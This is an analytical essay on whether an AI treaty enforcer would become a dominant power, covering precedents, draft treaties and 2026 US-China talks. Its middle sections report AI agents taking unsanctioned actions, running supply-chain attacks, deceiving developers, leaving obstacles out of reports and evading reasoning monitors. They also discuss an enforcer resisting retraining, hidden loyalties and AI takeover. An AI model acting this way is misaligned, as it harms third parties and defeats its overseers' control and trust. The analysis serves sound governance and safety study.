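The number of links affects safety as well as paperwork. Suppose each link independently has a 2 per cent chance a year of producing a serious false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is then about 18 per cent with ten pacts between pairs of states, and about 10 per cent with five links to a single enforcer. But errors at a single enforcer may not be independent. Someone who gained control of it could penalize all five states in the same hour, whereas an intruder in B's system would directly control only B's responses.

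Five countries could reduce the paperwork by signing one common rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the domestic example of American states that promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. A retaliation pact could likewise take effect only once enough countries had joined, so that none would be bound alone. Each of the five would still have to inspect the systems of the other four, for a total of 20 inspections, compared with five if each inspected a shared enforcer.

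Weak states have the most to lose from a pact in which each member retaliates for itself. A country without an AI industry can't threaten to race, and its embargo would barely hurt A. It needs the stronger members to promise to punish A on its behalf, as the League's members promised Ethiopia. Automation would make it harder for the stronger members to break that promise quietly, but they would control the automated systems.

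A 2026 proposal for a "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM combines the two designs. An international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced AI computing in a few secure facilities and could cut off access to the chips and models there. Each member state would also keep its own means of stopping dangerous work, from shared off-switches to acting alone in extreme cases. If someone captured the organisation, the members could still stop it. But any member could also use its power to act alone to disrupt work that the others consider legitimate.

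## Whether an effective enforcer becomes the dominant actor

A single enforcer can protect weak states only if it can hurt great powers, and an enforcer that can hurt great powers might end up ruling them. The argument has four premises:

1. To deter the strongest party, the enforcer must be able to impose a loss that this party can't avoid.
2. A power that can hurt the strongest party can hurt everyone else.
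3. The enforcer, or whoever directs it, can use the power for purposes other than the treaty.
4. Once the enforcer has the power, nobody can take it away.

If all four are true, the enforcer is a dominant actor, meaning one that no other actor or likely coalition can resist or remove.

### From Hobbes to the singleton

The argument is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and concluded that people can live in peace only under a sovereign strong enough to frighten them all. His sovereign promises nothing in return, and its subjects have no right to remove it. John Locke mocked this kind of reasoning in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), saying it assumed people so foolish that they would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke held that rulers have their power in trust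 and that the people can take it back.

Immanuel Kant considered the same problem among states in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He feared that a single world power would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, so he preferred a league of states that kept their freedom.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. An enforcer that nobody could remove would be able to prevent such threats, but it would control those major features only if it could use its coercive powers for more than enforcing the treaty.

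Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers more than governments. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine that acts as a "subtle enforcer", guaranteeing security and otherwise going almost unnoticed, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. By that standard, an automated retaliation pact that nearly every state had joined might also be a singleton, since a state that stayed out would face all the members at once.

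Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, which could end arms races, but also a danger. A badly governed country today may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them, copy them, or be invaded. A singleton that governs badly would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways.

### Whether the enforcer must overpower the strongest party

Several modest levers may be enough to deter A. In the main example used earlier, the expected penalty must exceed 0.35, on a scale where keeping the treaty is worth 1 to A. Four levers with an expected penalty of 0.12 each total 0.48, and any three total 0.36, so one can fail. A different custodian could hold each lever, so that a thief who captured one could threaten A with a loss of only 0.12. This protection disappears if the same AI operates all four.

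The enforcer may not need to hurt A, since an early warning to B can remove A's reason to cheat.

Both replies weaken as the value of dominance rises. In the earlier case where A values dominance at 3 instead of 2, a warning alone is not enough, and punishment would require nine of these levers, or ten in case one fails.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that if the United States deposited assets to back a promise not to use a decisive advantage in AI to destroy its rivals, the deposit could increase as the US economy grew. An enforcer's coercive powers would also have to grow with the economies of the states it polices, so a treaty may not be able to hold its enforcer to the modest powers it starts with.

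### Whether a hold over the strongest is a hold over everyone

Collateral, such as gold in the enforcer's vault, gives the enforcer power only over the state that deposited it. A chip lock likewise affects only the chips that contain it and the people who rent them. Aarne and Petrie would put such locks on specialised AI chips but not on personal communication devices, so that governments couldn't use the locks to silence individuals.

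Many existing levers, such as control over dollar payments or spare parts for American fighter jets, give their holder more power over small countries than over the United States. A lever that can hurt the strongest party must be designed for that party, and its designers can make it specific to that party.

This refutes the second premise, but the conclusion may still be true. An enforcer with power over only A and B could order them to impose sanctions on a third country, and they would obey if imposing sanctions harmed them less than the penalty for refusing. The third country would then be subject to an enforcer it had never given any power.

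### Whether a power to stop is a power to command

An enforcer that can only halt chips could still threaten to halt every chip in a country unless the government met its demands, even though it can't pass laws, collect taxes or send troops into a city. How much the enforcer could extract depends on how much the country would lose and whether the country can leave the treaty.

Suppose someone has captured the enforcer and can impose an expected loss of just over 0.35 at will. If A can't leave the treaty, it should give in to any demand that involves a smaller loss. If A can withdraw openly and recover control of its levers, it should refuse any demand that involves a loss of more than 0.1, because an open race from level positions is worth only 0.1 less to A than the treaty. A secret breach would remain unattractive, because the penalty would still apply.

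The right to withdraw would need a notice period with inspections, because otherwise A could announce it was leaving on the day it finished a secret run. A captured enforcer would still hold its levers during that period, so releasing them should not require its signature. The right to withdraw is also weak protection for a small state, which can't expect to get 0.9 from a race between great powers.

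Levers that the enforcer can use repeatedly are better suited to blackmail than those it can use only once. After it confiscates A's collateral, it has nothing left to threaten. If it controls a switch that it can turn off and on again, it can use that switch to back a new demand every month.

The parties can also limit the enforcer's discretion. Patell and Guest compare two ways of restricting a missile. One that disables itself on crossing a border only has to determine where it is, but one designed not to strike first has to determine who started the war. The simpler rule is easier to verify, and a missile that follows it is harder to deceive. The parties could tighten the limits suggested earlier for a bank's software in the same way, by fixing the size of each freeze in advance and requiring a signed finding that names the violator. An enforcer that can choose neither its target nor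 the size of the penalty has little to bargain with, unless somebody rewrites the software.

### Whether anyone could take the power back

A must be unable to remove the enforcer alone, or the treaty won't restrain A. But A, B and the other parties should be able to remove it together. Hobbes's sovereign and Consensus-1, the fictional enforcer in *AI 2027*, both fail this second requirement. Consensus-1's resistance to retraining protects the treaty from a government that changes its mind, but also makes the fourth premise true by design. Patell and Guest warn that the technology for permanently fixing an AI's goals could also fix badly chosen or malicious ones, and would suppress the ability to correct the AI after an accident. They see a similar conflict over whether to allow an override in a scheme that would automatically cut power to a country's military data centres if that country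 launched a first strike.

As a compromise, the parties could let the enforcer's powers expire unless renewed, and vote each year on whether to extend them to cover the next two years. If either bloc refused, the powers would last one more year, which is as long as the longest response window in Gan's model of a paused AI race. B would have time to prepare, and the powers would return to the parties without anyone's permission. If the enforcer controls chips through licences, the expiry has to unlock the chips. If it only ended the enforcer's authority to sign licences, every chip would stop when its last licence ran out.

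The case of the North Korea panel supports letting an enforcer's mandate continue by default if the enforcer only reports. Default continuation is a bad rule for an enforcer that can shut down data centres, because a minority that benefited from the enforcer could keep it in power against everyone else's wishes.

Splitting the keys also helps, as does denying the enforcer its own soldiers, money and computers. If it runs in the parties' data centres, their engineers can unplug it. But a sufficiently capable AI might take what the parties refused to give it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on a simulated company network that it had secured and given no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models gained control of the network's most sensitive part in every completed run, according to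 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model failed every time. The newer of the two successful models typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI could break into a bank or a chip-licensing system. But it is evidence that the enforcer's lack of official access is a weaker protection than it would have been two years earlier. Hostile governments can also use the same kind of AI to attack the enforcer.

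Dependence on the enforcer could make its power permanent even if the law didn't. After ten years, A and B may have closed their own monitoring agencies and scrapped weapons they no longer seemed to need. Either could still vote to end the arrangement, but both would be afraid of the consequences.

### If the AI itself rules

Even an enforcer without ambitions of its own might exceed its authority because it judged that doing so would help uphold the treaty. Recent tests show that AI agents sometimes exceed what their users have allowed to finish a task. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI cyber tests that involved real external systems.

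AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it simulated the whole environment and turned off the filters that normally block supply-chain attacks, to see what the model would attempt. The model deceived software developers with fake identities and put harmful code into software outside the scope of the test. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope.

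GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An enforcer that did the same might treat an automatic acknowledgement from the treaty's council as an order to shut down A's chips. The chips should therefore check for the council's signature themselves, so that a shutdown doesn't depend on how the AI interprets a message.

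In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. An enforcer could not work under that restriction, because it must be connected to every system it operates.

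GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, gives mixed evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An enforcer that left out known obstacles might tell its council that A had complied without mentioning that half of A's data centres had sent no data.

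These results are a reason not to give today's general-purpose agents control of a lever, but they don't establish how a purpose-built enforcer would behave. AISI says the main limitation of its study is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that notices might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. AISI also based its scenarios on earlier incidents, and warns that finding new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

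A perfect test score would be weak evidence that an enforcer would stay within its authority. If experts tested it on 300 realistic cases and it never overstepped, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an enforcer making 1,000 decisions a year might exceed its authority about ten times a year. The experts also couldn't give it real control over a great power's chips as a test.

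### If somebody captures the AI

A perfectly obedient enforcer would be the ideal tool for whoever could give it orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger within single countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might succeed without them. The report describes three ways this could happen, and each has a counterpart in a treaty-enforcing AI:

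- **Open loyalty to a leader.** The treaty might let one official, such as the head of the council, instruct the enforcer.
- **Secret loyalty.** An engineer from B might train the enforcer to overlook B's breaches, or to obey B when it receives a hidden signal.
- **Exclusive access.** B's government might keep an unrestricted copy of the enforcer's model and use it to plan against A.

Secret loyalty is especially worrying because A's experts could inspect the enforcer before signing and still miss it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and shared access to the most capable systems. These safeguards are reasonable for an enforcer too, but they would have to meet a higher standard, because anyone who captured the enforcer would gain its powers over every member, while capturing one country's systems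 might give them control of only that country.

Safeguards against people seizing the enforcer can conflict with safeguards against the AI itself taking over. An enforcer that refuses orders it considers illegitimate is harder for a thief to use, but the treaty parties may also struggle to correct it. If it instead obeys every properly signed order, the parties can correct it easily, but anyone who steals enough signing keys can redirect it. A small group that seized power this way would have to rely on the AI for work that thousands of people used to do, and would have few people left to check what the AI was doing. A human takeover could therefore make a later takeover by the AI easier.

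### If the key holders rule together

The third possibility is that the countries controlling the enforcer use it to dominate the rest, which could happen without a malfunction or a theft. Suppose A and B, the two leading AI powers, hold all the keys. They could use the enforcer to stop every other country from training advanced models, and share the benefits of their own models between themselves. Splitting the keys protects A and B from each other, but it doesn't protect countries without a key.

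This seems the most likely of the three, because governments would be using the system as they had built it and might sincerely call the result safety. It also seems the easiest to reverse, because A and B would remain rivals with their own armies, and their joint rule would end if they quarrelled. Until then, the rest of the world would be under the kind of master that Locke and Kant warned about.

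Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments in control of such a system could use it for their own interests. They suggest that states limit its use to genuine threats to international security and write protections into their laws or even constitutions. It might also be possible to make the chips permanently reject certain abusive rules, but they consider this technically difficult. Legal protections would restrain a government that respects its courts, but probably not one that has decided to dominate its neighbours.

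Good intentions at signing are a poor guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that leaders are replaced, and that those who stay may change their minds, particularly as dominance comes within reach. They also worry that new tools for making binding promises could let rivals force a state into unreasonable ones. For example, A and B might tell a small country to put locks on all its computers, knowing it could no longer object that such a promise was impossible to enforce.

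### From harmless to ruling

The table ranks the six powers by how much each would help somebody rule, not by how much damage it could do. Each power is ranked as if the enforcer had no others.

| Power | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Nearly harmless | Governments can reject a finding, unless the treaty obliges them to act on it |
| Forfeiting collateral | Limited | It hurts only the depositor, and only once |
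| Financial sanctions | Serious for states that depend on foreign banks | The enforcer can repeat the threat, but the country that hosts the payment system can cancel its access |
| Withholding or disabling weapons | Serious for every state with locked weapons | The enforcer can leave a state defenceless but needs somebody else to attack it |
| Shutting off compute | Moderate today, close to ruling if economies and armies come to run on locked chips | One refusal could stop factories, hospitals and weapons together |
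| Force | Ruling, if no coalition can defeat it | The enforcer can defend itself and seize the other levers |

Compute could move furthest up this scale. Aarne and Petrie note that if AI systems make up most of a country's military, whoever controls them controls the country. A chip-licensing treaty signed today would put a state's AI companies at risk, and without being amended, it would put the state itself at risk if its army came to depend on the same chips.

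Force differs from the enforcer's other powers because it undermines the safeguards on them. An enforcer with an army could ignore the expiry date on its grant of power, or seize the keys that the parties keep in three capitals. A force that could destroy one data centre but would lose to any major military would not let the enforcer rule anyone. However, it might also fail to deter the strongest party.

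Combining powers also brings an enforcer closer to being the dominant actor. If it could only stop A's chips, A might secretly buy unlocked ones abroad. If it could also read and block payments, it could detect the order, block the payment and stop A's existing chips before A could replace them.

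## Who could grant the powers, and why they might

No single government or company could give an enforcer all six powers, because each can hand over only the means of coercion it already holds. The table lists who holds the main ones now and what would transfer each one.

| Lever | Who holds it now | What would transfer it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | SWIFT under Belgian and EU law, the New York banks under American law, CIPS under Chinese law | Laws that make these institutions obey the enforcer's signed orders |
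| Reserves | The state that owns them and the custodian that keeps them | A deposit by the owner, or a freezing law in the custodian's country |
| Chip design | Nvidia, under American export law, and Chinese designers for China's own chips | A lock in each new design that accepts the enforcer's key |
| Chip fabrication | Mainly TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips | A contract or a Taiwanese law against making chips without the lock |
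| Lithography | ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns | Dutch export licences that depend on the enforcer's approval |
| Weapons codes | Each nuclear-armed government | Refitting the weapons so that they also need the enforcer's key |
| Armed forces | National governments | Orders that put units under the enforcer's command, and officers who obey them |

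TSMC or ASML could slow A's supply of new chips by refusing to deal with it. A lock needs more cooperation, since the designer must include it and the manufacturer must build it. Each company's government can also overrule it. If Nvidia promised its keys to an enforcer, the US government could forbid the transfer.

A state can give the AI coercive power over other states much more easily than over itself, because a government can repeal a law that binds it. To bind itself, a state has to do something it can't easily reverse, such as moving gold abroad or fitting its chips with a lock that needs a foreign signature.

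### Five routes to a grant

**A treaty among all parties.** If every state signed and contributed its own means of coercion, the enforcer could in theory act against any of them. States that stayed out would escape enforcement, and hesitant ones could demand weaker terms in return for joining. Drafters may be tempted to avoid these problems by postponing the question of enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on AI systems that need more than 10²⁴ operations. The parties would promise to take "appropriate measures" to enforce it and to negotiate in good faith over an agency. They would also have to test plans for halting a training run quickly, but each state would carry out its own plan.

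Even an established body with nearly universal membership can lose its power because of one member. When a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on a complaint, its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate with tariffs. But the loser may first appeal to the Appellate Body, whose judges the members appoint by consensus, so any one member can block appointments.

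The United States complained that these judges had exceeded their authority, and from 2017 it blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the number of judges fell from three to one, but an appeal needs three. A losing state can now suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court that can't hear cases, as Indonesia did in 2022 after the EU won a case about nickel exports. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute, but it binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

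The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but left one over appointments. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if one party could block the enforcer's budget or the hiring of its engineers.

**A joint grant by the two strongest countries.** The United States and China hold many of the levers in the table and could pressure the holders of the rest. The enforcer could then bind other countries without their consent, but it couldn't bind the United States or China unless each also gave it a lever against itself. The two countries couldn't ignore everyone else, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next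 developer reached them.

**The UN Security Council** can issue orders that bind every UN member, so it could tell all states to obey the enforcer. But each of the five permanent members can veto an order against itself. The snapback clause avoided a veto in Iran's case only because all five had accepted the clause in advance. The Council also has no bank, chip factory or army of its own to give the enforcer.

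The UN's founders intended it to have troops. Article 43 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, obliges members to make armed forces and bases available to the Security Council under special agreements, to be negotiated as soon as possible. Military chiefs from the five permanent members worked on the principles, and by April 1947 they had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply equal forces, while the others preferred contributions of different kinds. The five also disagreed about where to base the troops and how soon to send them home after an operation.

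UN members accepted a duty to supply forces to the Security Council but left the details to later agreements under Article 43. The talks on those agreements had stalled by mid-1948, and no state has ever signed one. When the Council has wanted to use military force, as in Korea in 1950 and over Kuwait in 1990, it has authorised willing governments to fight under their own commanders. A treaty that left the handover of the enforcer's keys to a later agreement could fail in the same way.

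**A supplier acting alone.** This is the fastest option, as Washington showed in June 2026 when it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It binds the supplier's customers, but not the supplier or anyone who can buy elsewhere. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Even if he is right, each new restriction gives China another reason to catch up.

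An AI that received its powers from one government would also look like that government's agent, so another government, such as China's, would have little reason to accept its findings.

**An emergency grant after a disaster.** Fear can make governments act quickly. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered all states to freeze terrorists' money, and the order still applies. After an AI disaster, frightened governments might give an enforcer powers they had refused for years. But a government that blamed its rival for the disaster, or saw an opportunity in it, might stay out.

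They could grant only means of coercion that already existed. Banks could freeze accounts within days, but on Petrie and Aarne's estimates, most of the important chips would not have locks for roughly four to eight years. A hurried grant is also likely to be badly drafted, so it should expire early. The *International Agreement* offers a model for this. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits on AI at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

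### The plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the technology. The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist.

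The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published that March, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. The same mines and plants could serve both reactors and bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of the officials who ran them. The report instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, while countries did safer work under licence. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be in breach, whatever it planned to do with the uranium.

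The report relied on early warning and a balance of facilities, and did not specify punishments. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs. The seizing country would need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he called for "an international law with teeth in it". Owning a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority would bring swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Acheson thought these additions would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

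Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would transfer its knowledge and facilities in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, and the plan set no date for this. Meanwhile, other countries would have to let the Authority survey their territory and take control of their uranium.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would have six months to pass laws punishing violators on its own territory, and the Security Council veto would remain.

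Each sequence left one side exposed. The Soviet proposal required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its monopoly. In July, while the delegates were still negotiating, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could not impose the plan, and it reported deadlock in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

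A better sequence might not have saved the plan. American allies would probably have outvoted Soviet ones in the Authority, foreign managers would have controlled part of Soviet industry, and Stalin already had a bomb programme. An AI treaty could still borrow the idea of international ownership. If an authority ran every large data centre, inspectors wouldn't need to work out what A's own data centre was computing, because A would not be allowed to have one.

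### When a strong state would agree

A state that leads today but expects to be overtaken has a reason to lock in the present balance. The United States was in roughly this position in 1946, since its nuclear monopoly could not last. But the challenger can see the same trend and will want to wait until it is stronger. Locking in the balance appeals to both sides only if neither is confident of winning.

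In the main example, an open race is worth 1.8 times a bloc's chance of winning and the treaty is worth 1, so a bloc prefers the treaty only if its chance of winning is below about 56 per cent. Both blocs will sign only if each one's chance of winning is in a narrow range, between about 44 and 56 per cent.

Strong states are more willing to sign the more they fear the race and the less they fear the enforcer. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a bloc would still sign. The last column assumes the bloc faces an expected loss of 0.1 from wrongful penalties or somebody's capture of the enforcer.

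| Risk of catastrophe in a race | If the enforcer is harmless | If the enforcer costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 50% |
| 30% | 71% | 64% |
| 50% | Any chance short of certainty | 90% |

In the top row, a cost of 0.1 is enough to prevent agreement, because the two blocs can't both have a chance below 50 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, even a bloc with a clear lead would accept a somewhat dangerous enforcer. So leaders who disagree about the risks of AI will also disagree about whether an enforcer is worth having.

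A strong state may also sign because it keeps a veto. If the veto covers penalties against the state itself, however, the treaty no longer deters it. The state could instead keep a veto over new rules and new powers, but not over findings that it had broken an existing rule. This would protect it from a treaty that grew stricter after it signed, without letting it excuse its own breaches.

### Grants that wait for one another

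A and B could avoid the dispute of 1946 by making each grant conditional on the other. Each might deposit a signed grant with a custodian, and neither grant would take effect until the custodian had both.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 similarly requires 44 named states to ratify it before it enters into force. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force. The rule protects each state from being bound alone, but it also lets any of the 44 delay the treaty for all the others. An AI treaty could require fewer ratifications, but that would leave more potential violators outside it when it took effect.

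Granting the powers in stages reduces the harm from a broken promise. Suppose blocs A and B will each give the enforcer powers worth an expected penalty of 0.5, in five equal steps, and each waits for proof of the other's step before taking its next one. If B stops partway, A has exposed itself to an expected penalty at most 0.1 higher than B's.

But A would gain 0.35 from a breach in the main example, and the penalties don't exceed that until the fourth step. Until then, the treaty has to rely on something else, such as inspectors who can warn B early. Larger steps would shorten this period but increase the risk for whichever bloc moved first.

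Some levers are easier to exchange in this way than others. Two blocs could activate a pair of chip keys at the same moment, but gold takes time to ship and laws take time to pass. Knowledge can't be given up at all. If the United States had destroyed its bombs in 1946, its scientists would still have known how to make more. A bloc ahead in AI would likewise keep what its researchers had learned.

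### MIRI's draft agreement

The *International Agreement*, written by researchers at MIRI, includes the full text of a treaty under which states would do all the enforcing themselves. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the cap in A's example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

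The Executive Council that governs the agreement would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to consent to its decisions, and either could overrule the technical body that tracks the chips. Other countries could sign the agreement without gaining a seat.

This arrangement makes it hard for the Council to act against its own members. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The text does not exempt findings of a violation from the consensus rule, so either country could presumably also block a finding against itself and the penalties that might follow. These include extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and a call for sanctions. The Council could act against any other country as soon as its two members agreed.

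Article XII compensates for this by letting parties act without a vote. A party with credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. It should normally try sanctions and other milder measures first. It must publish its reasons, limit the action to what is necessary, and stop when the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but again a Council member could probably veto criticism of itself. Between the United States and China, this would resemble MAIM with written rules, because each would have to stop the other's breach by its own means.

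Article XII also applies to states that never signed. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could attack their AI projects. A treaty can't normally impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, so the drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run counts as one. The treaty's promise not to retaliate also wouldn't bind a non-member that was attacked.

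A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The drafters mention stronger safeguards against withdrawal, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or chip licences that need several countries' approval. They leave these out of the draft, so the treaty would not create the controls a separate enforcer would need.

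Taiwan is another difficulty, because TSMC's factories are there and China claims the island. The drafters suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The two leading powers would have less control under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book about superintelligence. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions need only a majority, so eight members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that government's objection. This would restrain the two strongest states more effectively, but it would give them more reason not to join.

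### What governments have agreed so far

MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They describe a possible path in six stages, starting with joint declarations, shared information and secure channels between officials. Negotiations over binding limits come in the third stage, and the power to punish comes only in the fourth, with the formal agreement. The 2026 talks between the United States and China are near the start of that path.

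US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

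Outside experts expected little more than a system for reporting accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

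Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct line for warnings (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

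None of these announcements is known to give anyone the power to punish a breach. If both governments keep to the military understanding, it would also rule out an enforcement AI that could order a major attack by itself, but not one that only reported breaches or froze money.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September doesn't grant such a power either. The companies, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Nvidia controls one of the levers in the table, and signing the accord did not transfer that control to anyone.

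Trump also told other leaders, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but his proposals there concern open-source AI, shared cloud computing and help for developing countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments remain divided over AI chips and export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.
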